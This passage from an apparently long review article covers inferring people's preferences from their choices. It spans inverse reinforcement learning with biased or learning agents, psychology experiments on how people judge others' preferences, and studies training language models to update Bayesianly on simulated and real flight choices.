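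The conclusion therefore depends mostly on a prior about what the traveller knew. More data would help, because the traveller certainly knows about route B by the fifth morning. Another trip on B would raise the probability that v is 0.60 from 51% to 89%, and a trip on A would lower it to 12%.

In longer problems, more data may not be enough, because behaviour alone cannot in general determine preferences, beliefs and the discount factor together, as Rawat and Rust point out. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues did this for professional tennis players in a 2025 study cited by Rawat and Rust. The researchers could reasonably assume that a player values winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0, so they inferred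 how players think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes the same approach to attention. It assumes that the rewards of simulated drivers are known and recovers their attentional biases in traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. It leaves inferring rewards and biases together to later work.

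### Learning biases from data

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases to include, and the wrong choice can lead to wrong conclusions about a person's preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer whose model includes no bias except hyperbolic discounting might wrongly infer that she enjoys writing late at night.

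Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead. They trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, taking a maze and its rewards as input and producing a policy. With the right planner, any reward function can produce any behaviour, so they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes, and tested two further assumptions separately.

One assumption was that the observer knows what the person wants in some mazes. They fitted the network to behaviour in 7,000 mazes with known rewards. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other mazes until it reproduced the person's behaviour.

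The other assumption was that the person is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both methods on 12 simulated agents. Six chose without noise: an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a program earned when it acted on the inferred rewards.

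| Planner used for inference | All 12 agents | Optimal agent only |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal choice | 67% | 87% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann choice | 80% | 74% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86% | 89% |
| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning, assuming near-optimal choice | 72% | 98% |

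Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network. Their conclusion holds for the agents without noise. For the five of these that were biased, exact planning earned between 88% and 99%, although it wrongly assumed near-optimal choice, while the learned planners earned between 81% and 92%. But exact planning did very badly with some of the noisy agents, so its overall average was lower than that of either successful learned planner.

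Without the near-optimal start, the network inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour better. In mazes with new walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimal. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have selected the network that was worse at inferring preferences.

A learned planner is also harder to interpret than Evans and colleagues' model. A person can interpret and question the discount strength k, but cannot read the bias a network has learned directly from its weights. The study used 8,000 policies per agent, far more than an observer could usually collect from one person.

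### Biases that reveal preferences

Biases can make preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan compared a perfectly rational person with people who had various biases, assuming that the observer knew each bias exactly. They modelled each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. An optimist, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes.

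They tested this in 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, some strength gave better inference than rational choice after 30 actions. The comparison favours the biases, because the researchers picked the best strength for each, and many other strengths made inference worse.

A bias can make preferences easier to infer, as in a driving simulation where a car has to merge into traffic. The observer considers four equally likely reward functions that differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges normally under most of them, but goes off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed. Watching the driver reduces the observer's initial uncertainty of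 ln 4 ≈ 1.39 by 0.70 if she plans three steps ahead, 0.56 if she plans five and only 0.004 if she plans seven.

Random errors can have the same effect, because their frequency shows how strong a preference is. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some problems an observer can infer the reward function completely from a Boltzmann chooser's policy but learn nothing about it from a rational person's.

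The observer benefits from a person's bias only by modelling it correctly. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers, the results were sometimes worse than making no inference at all. However, an observer who knew only the type of bias, not its strength, still did better in many cases than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. All the people in these tests were simulated, so the tests do not show how easily an observer could identify a real person's type of bias.

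### Agents who are still learning

People change their behaviour as they learn a task, but most IRL methods assume a fixed policy. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) replaces the fixed policy with a learning rule. For each possible reward function, the observer works out what rewards the person would have received so far, updates a simulated learner with those rewards, and computes the probability of the person's next actions under the Boltzmann rule.

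A learner can reveal preferences that an expert would not. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste in fruit. Now suppose a newcomer presses one button, gets an apple, and assumes that this button always gives apples. A fruit is worth 1 to her if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't. With β = 2, she presses the same button again with probability 0.88 if she likes apples and 0.12 if she doesn't. If she presses it again, an observer who thought both tastes equally likely should be 88% confident that she likes apples.

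On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan found that learners could reveal more about the reward function than experts when choices were noisy (β = 2), but revealed less when choices were reliable (β = 10). When an observer wrongly treated a learner as an expert, the probability of the true reward function was barely above its initial 4% after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

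Wrong assumptions about the details of the learning rule mattered less. One parameter of the rule, between 0 and 1, sets how much the learner relies on the rewards she received rather than her own estimates of future rewards. When its true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Giles and Chan tested only simulated learners.

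### Rewarding only the last action

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer without knowing how the person learns. A learner's *regret* is the reward she would have earned by always taking the best action minus the reward she did earn. They assume her regret after T rounds is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. Her average regret per round then shrinks towards zero, which makes her a *no-regret* learner. The observer sees her actions but not her rewards, and proposes a reward function in each round before seeing her next action.

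A simple rule works well in this setting. It gives the learner's last action a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. If a user of a film service watched a thriller last night, the rule implies that she likes only thrillers.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure how much reward someone would lose by following the observer's proposals, with rewards between 0 and 1. The proof takes three steps:

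1. In the first round, the observer has to guess, which loses at most 1.
2. In every later round, the best action under the proposed reward function is the learner's previous action. The loss is therefore exactly what the learner lost one round earlier.
3. The losses after the first round add up to no more than the learner's own regret, so the total is at most 1 + f(T).

If f(T) is √T, the total loss after 10,000 rounds is at most 101, or about 0.01 per round.

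This heuristic rule is easy to interpret and entirely predictable, and its guarantee holds for any no-regret learner. But it always recommends what the learner has just done, so it cannot help her learn faster.

For problems with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the rule separately in each state and give a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. The bound also assumes that a wrong guess does not affect which states come next. Without this assumption, an observer whose first guess led down a one-way road to a place with no rewards could lose reward in every later round, even if the learner never made a mistake.

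### Why the last action is not enough

The last-action rule finds good actions but does not recover the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover it for every no-regret learner.

Suppose the learner always takes the same one of two actions. She has no regret whether both actions are worth 0.5 or hers is worth 1 and the other 0. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so must make the same proposals. The two reward functions are √0.5 ≈ 0.71 apart, so the proposals are on average at least 0.35 away from one of them, and the total error in that case grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

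The observer needs to know more about the learner or about the rewards. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the observer knows the learner's algorithm. One common algorithm, upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried that option, so the learner returns to options it has rarely tried.

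Suppose that near the end of 10,000 rounds, the learner tries an inferior option for about the hundredth time and has taken the best option in nearly all the other rounds. The bonuses are about 0.43 for the inferior option and 0.04 for the best one. The learner has just switched between them, so their totals of average reward plus bonus must be almost equal. The inferior option's average reward is therefore lower by about 0.43 − 0.04 = 0.39.

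Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy of this kind of inference. If the learner tries an inferior option n times on average, no observer can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) when estimating its reward. A learner who tries bad options less often therefore reveals less about them. Some no-regret learners reveal almost nothing. For example, a learner may try options at random for a fixed period and then stay with the best. Her random trials do not depend on the rewards, so they contain no information about how much worse the other options are.

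An observer who knows the form of the rewards can infer a learner's preferences without knowing the learner's algorithm. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer how much advertisers value a click from their bids in online auctions, assuming only that the advertisers are no-regret learners. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues that real bids in frequent auctions often do not fit economists' usual assumption that each bid is the best response to the others, because the bids rise and fall in cycles and look as if algorithms produced them.

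Suppose an advertiser's bids win 100 clicks a day for $50. A higher bid would have won 150 clicks for $90, and a lower one 60 clicks for $26. If she has no regret, neither bid would have left her better off. The 50 extra clicks from the higher bid are then worth at most the extra $40, so a click is worth at most $0.80 to her. The 40 clicks she would have lost with the lower bid are worth at least the $24 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least $0.60. Allowing for a regret of up to $2 a day widens the range to between $0.55 and $0.84. The inference works because the observer can calculate what other bids would have earned her for any assumed value of a click.

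### Averaging a noisy learner's choices

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study learners who, in each round, apply the Boltzmann rule to their current estimates of the rewards. These estimates approach the true rewards, and their errors add up to at most f(T) over T rounds. Because such a learner never entirely stops taking any action, her choices keep revealing her reward estimates for all of them.

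The observer can then use an averaging strategy, which takes the share of past rounds in which she chose each action and finds the rewards that would produce those shares under the Boltzmann rule:

R(a) = (1/β) × (log share(a) − average log share) + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the estimator that sets the reward to (log π)/β. When choices have no later consequences, it gives the true rewards up to a constant if the Boltzmann rule and β are correct and the shares match the final choice probabilities. In problems with several states, it estimates the values of actions, so it does not separate immediate rewards from later ones.

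The proof divides the error in the shares into two parts. The first is due to chance, since a learner who takes an action with probability 0.75 will not take it in exactly 75% of rounds. This part shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t rounds. The second comes from rounds in which the learner's estimates were wrong. It is at most (β/2) × f(t)/t, which also shrinks to zero. Converting shares into rewards magnifies both errors if some actions are rare, because the conversion uses logarithms, and a small error in a small share changes its logarithm a lot.

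Suppose a traveller picks routes at random for 100 mornings while learning, and then takes A on 75% of mornings. With β = 1, the true difference between the routes is $1.10. After 1,000 mornings in total, the expected share of A is 72.5%, from which an observer would infer a difference of $0.97. After 10,000 mornings, the expected share is 74.75%, which gives $1.09. Ignoring the first 100 mornings would be more accurate, but the observer would need to know when the learning ended.

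The guarantee covers only the rounds after the learner has tried every action at least once, which could take a long time on a service with thousands of films. It also requires the observer to know β, since a wrong value rescales all the inferred differences.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that for a Boltzmann learner choosing in a single state, some algorithm can keep the total KL divergence between the predicted and true Boltzmann policies below a constant times β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. They also conjecture a similar bound for several states. They do prove that if the divergence is small, following the proposals would lose little reward.

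For a single state, the averaging result already gives a weaker guarantee about lost reward. If every estimated reward is within δ of the true one, the action that looks best is at most 2δ worse than the one that is actually best. But that guarantee weakens when some actions are rare, whereas the conjectured bound does not depend on how rare they are.

### Richer models and remaining ambiguity

Even an observer with unlimited data and a correct model of a person's bias may not learn enough to give good advice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount the future hyperbolically or in some other way that a constant discount factor cannot describe. They prove that in almost any environment with a time limit, such a person's behaviour does not determine what she should do if she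 discounted the future by a constant factor γ, unless she already discounts the next step by exactly γ.

In one of their examples, buying a gym membership has utility −1, exercising has −16, the benefits one step later have 30, and going home has 0. A naive person who divides utility d steps away by 1 + d expects −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from joining and exercising, so she joins. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

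Suppose another person enjoys signing up, which is worth 1 to her, and dislikes exercise, which is worth −1 and brings her no benefit. Joining and exercising are then worth the same to her as to the first person, so if both follow the Boltzmann rule with the same β, they behave identically. But without discounting, the first person would gain 14 from exercising after she joins, while the second would lose 1, so a reminder to go to the gym would help the first person and annoy the second.

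Under ordinary discounting, reward functions that produce the same Boltzmann behaviour also have the same best policy in that environment. Modelling the bias therefore makes the observer's account of the person more realistic, but the remaining ambiguity matters more. Assuming ordinary discounting would not solve the problem, because the observer would only be ignoring one of the two explanations.

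The observer can tell them apart with more facts. If the observer knows that membership costs 1 in the same units and that going home is worth 0, the only benefit of exercise that fits the behaviour is 30. The observer could also ask her whether she wishes she went more often.

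## How people infer one another's preferences

People often work out what others want from a few actions, without a formal method. If a colleague passes up a bag of four sweets to take one piece of liquorice, we conclude that she likes liquorice. Psychologists have tested whether such judgements follow from a model of how people choose or from rules about visible features of the choice, such as how many sweets she passed up.

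### Ranking 47 choices

In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), Jern, Lucas and Kemp gave 43 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed one or more bags of sweets and which bag someone had taken. That bag always contained a particular sweet, X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X.

The researchers compared this order with the predictions of an inverted choice model. The model assumes that a bag's utility is the sum of the utilities of its sweets and that people choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over the utility of X for each card.

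Suppose each sweet has a 40% chance of being worth 2 to a person and is otherwise worth 1. If she takes sweet X instead of one other sweet, the probability that X is worth 2 to her rises to 51%. If she takes X instead of a bag of four others, it rises to 63%. If she takes a bag containing X and three others instead of a single sweet, the probability stays at about 40%, because nearly everyone would take the bag.

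Jern and colleagues ordered the cards in two ways, by the expected utility of X and by the probability that X was the person's favourite. They also tested two parts of Bayes' rule separately. *Representativeness* is how probable the choice would be if X were the favourite. *Surprise* is how improbable the choice is without assuming what the person likes.

Another 42 students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how tolerable the person choosing seemed to find shock X. The table shows how many places, on average, each prediction was from the students' mean ranking. A random order would be off by about 15 places.

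| Basis for the ranking | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of X | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Probability that X is the favourite (or most tolerable) | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Surprise alone | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Representativeness alone | 17.8 | 17.3 |

Representativeness does badly because it does not account for other explanations for a choice. If the only bag contains X, someone who loves X is certain to take it, so a forced choice counts as the strongest possible evidence. Surprise fails for a different reason, which is that an improbable choice can be uninformative. If there are four bags and all of them contain X, any particular choice is fairly improbable but reveals nothing about the person's preference for X.

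### Models based on surface features

The students might instead have relied on surface features of the choices. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features, including the number of sweets in the chosen bag, the number of bags passed up and whether every bag contained X. One model scored each card by a weighted sum of its features. Another sorted the cards by one feature and used further features to break ties.

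The researchers fitted both feature models to each student's ranking of the sweets, but fitted no parameters in the inverted model. Even so, for most students both feature models needed at least four features to match the inverted model's accuracy. For 14 of the 41 students in the analysis, the weighted sum could not match it even with all ten features.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) reanalysed the same rankings in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. They fitted the feature weights to 37 choices, used five more to select the features, and predicted the order of the last five. Over 500 random splits of the sweets data, the average rank correlation with the students' order was 0.77 for the feature-based predictions and 0.98 for the inverted model. A fitting method that penalises large weights raised the feature-based correlation to 0.85.

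The evidence from the shocks is weaker. The inverted model scored 0.90 in the same test, but the features scored 0.88 with penalised weights. For 21 of 39 students, a single feature fitted the ranking better than the inverted model. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because a ranking based on one feature depends only on the choice of feature and its direction. But the students did not share a simple rule, since each of five features fitted best for at least one of the 21.

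Some of these students may have used a different version of the inverted model. The 2017 comparison ranked the cards only by expected utility. In 2011, the researchers had found four groups of students who ranked the shocks similarly. Expected utility best fitted a group of 8 students, and the probability that X was the most tolerable shock best fitted a group of 12. Features best fitted the other two groups, which had 9 students in total. Another 10 students belonged to no group.

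The two criteria can give different results for shocks. If someone accepts four shocks including X instead of one different shock, this is strong evidence under expected utility that she tolerates X. But the choice does not show whether she minds X less than the other three.

In 2011, Jern and colleagues considered the feature-based approach psychologically implausible, but in 2017 they wrote that their analyses "do not discredit" it. Two common alternatives to the Boltzmann rule fitted the rankings of sweets almost equally well, so the experiment also does not show which choice model people assume.

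### Conflicting cues and repeated choices

Earlier psychologists had proposed cues of this kind without saying how to weigh them. They suggested that a choice is better evidence that someone likes X if she got fewer other things with it, or if she gave up more. Newtson found in 1974 that people tend to rely on the first cue when the two conflict, but he could not explain why.

Jern and colleagues repeated his experiment with sweets and 20 participants per comparison. Lee takes a bag containing X and one other sweet, and passes up two bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes a bag containing only X, and passes up two bags of one sweet each. Lee gives up more sweets, but participants judged that Rachel liked X more. The inverted model predicts this because Lee may have wanted the other sweet in his bag. With the simple utilities above, the probability that X is worth 2 is 56% for Rachel and 54%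 for Lee.

A list of cues also has to change when the options are unpleasant. Jern and Kemp show in *Decision factors that support preference learning* that three of the four cues they studied should then reverse. Taking more sweets along with sweet X is weaker evidence of liking X, but accepting more shocks along with shock X is stronger evidence of tolerating it. The inverted model predicts these reversals once its prior gives shocks negative utilities.

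In a further experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare choices that would be equally informative if everyone always took the best option. For example, a repeated choice would then add no information. Participants nevertheless treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, which suggests that they expect some noise in other people's choices. The experiment does not show whether they attribute this noise to mistakes or to reasons an observer cannot see.

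### Goods that people combine

Simple rules did better in a study of goods that people use together. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum told 480 participants about someone's choice between two bundles of goods and asked which of two new bundles the person should take. Some of the 11 scenarios used substitutes, such as two brands of cherry soda, and others used complements, such as bicycle frames and wheels, which are useful only in a fixed proportion.

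The researchers inverted a choice model with a different utility function for each type of scenario. With amounts A and B and an unknown weight α between 0 and 1, these included:

- substitutes: αA + (1 − α)B
- complements: the smaller of αA and (1 − α)B

They compared these models with rules that calculate no utilities. The "max" rule identifies which good the person seems to prefer and picks the bundle with more of it. The "ratio" rule treats the proportions in the chosen bundle as ideal and picks the new bundle whose proportions are closest to them.

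The heuristic rules matched people's judgements about as well as the utility models did. In the four scenarios with substitutes, correlations with those judgements averaged about 0.90 for both the corresponding utility model and the max rule. In the four with complements, they averaged 0.82 for the utility model and 0.83 for the ratio rule.

The utility models better captured how confident people were. In one scenario, John chose a holiday with three beach days and four cruise days over one with four beach days and two cruise days. He now has to choose between five days of each and eight beach days with two cruise days. The max rule implies that he prefers cruising and will choose five of each.

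If the two kinds of day are substitutes, John's first choice shows only that he values a beach day less than two cruise days. Five of each is better only if he values a beach day less than one cruise day. With the prior that Bergen and colleagues used, and ignoring noise, the probability that he does is about 68%. They left open which approach is more promising, and suggested testing bundles of different sizes, because utility models generally favour larger bundles and the rules do not always.

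### Desires and beliefs from movement

Psychologists have applied the same idea to movement since 2009, when *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum) proposed that people infer goals by inverting a model of planning. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs and limited vision to such a model.

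In one animation, a student leaves his office for lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. People who watch this infer that he most wanted Mexican food and expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears. A rule that people want whatever they walk towards could not explain this inference.

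The researchers compared the full model with two incomplete versions and with a weighted combination of motion cues. In a first experiment, participants rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenes. In a second, they used someone's path to infer the locations of three food carts they could not see. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with participants' average judgements.

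| Method | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Model in which the person already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Model in which walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Motion cues predicted beliefs as well as the full model did and far better than the incomplete models. Inverting a model of choice therefore helps only if the model includes the right causes of behaviour. Using the cues required fitting ten weights in the first experiment and another 48 in the second.

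The full model's score for desires overstates how precisely the model predicts people's ratings. The 73 scenes fell into seven types, and the ratings of desire varied mainly between types. Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the ratings.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to people building with blocks, where a builder may lift one block so that those resting on it fall into place. The model simulates the builder's body and gravity. It matched people's judgements better than a version without gravity, and better than rules that measured how far the blocks were from a possible final arrangement.

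### Cues that suggest goals

Inverting a model is slow if there are many possible goals, and a rule based on cues may suggest goals that make no sense of the person's actions. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, combine the two. In their task, called Block Words, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses which word she is spelling. Their method does the following after each move:

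1. Propose a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far.
2. Weight each new word by how well it explains all the moves, and correct for how likely the cues were to suggest it.
3. Update the weight of each earlier guess by how well it explains the latest move.
4. Keep a small random sample of guesses, favouring those with high weights.

Suppose the person stacks "i" on "nk", which suggests "pink". If she then puts "t" on top of the "p", she would have to move the "t" again to spell "pink". The cues still suggest "pink", but by Bayes' rule she is unlikely to be spelling it.

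The researchers compared the method's guesses with those of 100 people in 16 scenarios. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, the overlap was between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many words the method kept. Exact Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and cues alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. When the participants were split into two halves, the overlap between the halves' guesses was only 0.44.

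These differences are small, but the pattern of errors also supports the combined method. When cues suggested words that the moves had made irrational, people did considerably better than cues alone. But people were slow to abandon misleading early guesses, a mistake that exact inference should avoid. The combined method fitted people best when it kept only two words, whereas exact inference had to consider between 145 and 807. With only two words kept, a misleading cue could displace the right answer.

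The researchers excluded 139 of 800 sets of responses because the participants had added guesses but never removed any. They took this as a failure to follow the instructions. If some of these participants were really not checking their earlier guesses, the exclusions made people look more like the combined method than they are.

### The computation and the steps

These experiments mostly test what people conclude, and different mental steps can lead to the same conclusion. Psychologists often use David Marr's distinction between the *computational level*, which describes the problem and its solution, and the *algorithmic level*, which describes the steps that produce the solution. Baker and colleagues make their claim at the computational level, and say that people may reach the same conclusions by simpler steps than their program uses.

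A heuristic process can therefore carry out a Bayesian computation, at least approximately. Someone who puts every card with X in all the bags at the bottom of the pile agrees with Bayes' rule about those cards without calculating a probability. The students' rankings are slight evidence of such a process. They put cards with only one bag below cards with several bags that all contained X, although neither kind gives any information about the person's preference for X. Jern and colleagues suggest the students noticed that a person with only one bag had made no choice.

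### Whether people are right

Nobody could check the students' rankings against true preferences, because the people who chose the sweets were imaginary. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, could check accuracy because their simulated agents had known goals. The agents were simple shapes that moved and pushed objects, and 200 participants judged each agent's goal and the relationships between agents. Participants identified 78% of the goals, out of 36 possibilities, and 89% of the relationships, which were friendly, neutral or adversarial.

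Ying and colleagues' model, which also uses cues to propose goals before checking them against a simulation, came close to people's accuracy overall. When two agents pulled an object in different directions, the model classified their relationship as adversarial in 91% of cases. A neural network that relied on motion cues never did, often because it classified their joint movement as cooperation. But the model identified only 59% of the agents' goals in these scenes, compared with 76% for people.

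Real preferences are harder to check than the goals of simulated shapes, and people's own tastes affect how they judge the preferences of others. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, in which people's attitudes towards political candidates influenced what they thought other voters felt about the same candidates, even when those voters had voted differently. An algorithm that reproduced these judgements perfectly would also reproduce that influence.

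## How language models infer preferences from choices

A language model learns general expectations about people from text in which people describe what they like and why they did things. It may therefore correctly predict that a traveller wants a cheap flight before it has any data on her choices. To infer how she differs from other travellers, it has to revise that prediction as she makes choices.

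### The flight task

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models infer preferences from choices by having them recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. The user then says which flight she prefers.

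Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four flight features, and a positive weight means that she likes high values. To get her utility for a flight, multiply each feature's value by her weight for it and add the results. She always picks the flight with the highest utility. There are 625 possible combinations of weights, which gives 624 users after excluding the one whose weights are all zero.

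There are so few possible combinations of weights that a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu and colleagues call their program the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating every combination as equally likely, and after each round it rules out those under which the user would have picked a different flight.

Suppose only price and duration mattered, and each could only be low (0) or high (1). There would be 24 possible users. If one of them chooses a cheap, long flight over an expensive, short one, her weight for duration must be higher than her weight for price, which is true of 10 users. If she then chooses the cheaper of two equally long flights, her weight for price must be negative, which leaves 7. Of these, four like long flights, two do not care about duration and one prefers short flights. The assistant would therefore assign a 57% probability to her liking long flights. This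 is correct for the simulated users, because every combination of weights is equally common among them, but few real travellers want to spend longer on a plane.

After each round, the researchers tested the models on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving feedback. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. They also asked people to act as the assistant for 48 of the simulated users.

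| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Five of the eight models gained three percentage points or less from four more rounds of evidence. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than people did, but after five rounds it had only reached the Bayesian Assistant's first-round level. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did describing the flights in numbers or extending the conversation to 30 rounds.

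All these models are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The training experiments that followed are more informative because they compare ways of teaching the same model.

### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues further trained three of the smaller models on example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, which they call *oracle teaching*, the assistant in the examples always recommended the user's preferred flight. In the other, *Bayesian teaching*, it made the same recommendations as the Bayesian Assistant, which were often wrong, especially in the early rounds.

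The trained models then recommended flights. They also recommended hotels and products from a simulated online shop, neither of which had appeared in training. The table shows how often the models were right in the final round.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian | 76% | 66% | 73% |
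| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Oracle | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Oracle | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian | 68% | 59% | 69% |

A model learns more from guesses than from correct answers because the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. Suppose the user who took two cheap flights is the one in seven who prefers short flights. An oracle example would show the assistant recommending a short flight to her, although her choices so far suggest that she likes long ones, while a Bayesian example would show the recommendation that the evidence supports.

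With unlimited examples, such cases would average out. The probability that Bayes' rule gives for each new flight is the share of users with the same past choices who would pick it. A model trained on enough correct answers should therefore learn nearly the same thing as one trained on the Bayesian examples, which already reflect this average. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they ruled out two alternatives and concluded that the examples helped because of their Bayesian content.

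The models trained this way agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. Gemma also became more sensitive to how informative a choice was. For example, a choice between two flights that differ only in price is more informative about the user's attitude to price than a choice between flights that differ in everything. The untrained Gemma showed no such sensitivity, and the version trained on correct answers showed less than the version trained this way.

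The researchers also had the simulated users ask the models what the users preferred, for example how much they cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5. A simple program then used the answers to pick a flight. These picks were generally more accurate than the models' own recommendations, so the models could describe a user's preferences better than they could act on them. A person can also read and correct the inferred preferences. The method works only if someone can write a formula that turns the answers into a choice, which is easy for flights with four features.

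The online shop was a harder test of transfer. Its products were real, with long descriptions, and a user might want a machine-washable shirt or one in size XL. The range of possible preferences is so large that an exact Bayesian assistant for the shop would be difficult to write. Training on flights still improved the recommendations, but training directly on the shop's data improved them more. Bayesian teaching had a smaller advantage over oracle teaching here, only three percentage points for Qwen.

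### Real travellers

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the simulated users with 500 people, who stated their preferences and chose a flight in each of five rounds. The untrained models predicted these choices well after a single round but did not improve with more rounds. The researchers attribute this to the models' general expectations, since most people share some preferences, such as wanting cheaper flights.

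An untrained model could therefore predict a traveller's choices without learning anything from them. Detecting this requires comparing results between rounds or looking at users with unusual tastes, because a single accuracy figure would not reveal it.

The models trained with Bayesian teaching improved from round to round and always beat those trained on correct answers. They clearly beat the untrained models only in some cases. The gain was large for people whose choices fully matched their stated preferences.

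More surprisingly, the models with Bayesian teaching predicted people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant that had taught them. The assistant's calculations were exact, but it assumed that users always pick the flight they like best, and participants' choices often contradicted their stated preferences. This assumption is like setting β too high. The assistant also assumed that every combination of tastes is equally common, which probably made it less accurate too. The language models had learned to update as the assistant did, but they were less rigid about inconsistent choices and may have kept some of what they had learned about people before the teaching.

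### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A model could agree with Bayes' rule without doing anything like a Bayesian calculation. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined the inner workings of Qiu and colleagues' models to find out. By a model's *belief* they mean a probability for each possible weight that the user might give to a feature. They set four requirements for counting a model as a Bayesian decision maker:

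1. It makes the recommendations that Bayes' rule implies.
2. Its internal activity encodes the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. Its recommendations depend on those encoded beliefs.
4. It turns the beliefs into a choice by comparing the expected utility of the options.

The table compares the two trained versions of Gemma 2 9B.

| Measure | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
|---|---|---|
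| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Divergence of encoded beliefs from the assistant's after four rounds (0 is a perfect match) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to an altered belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
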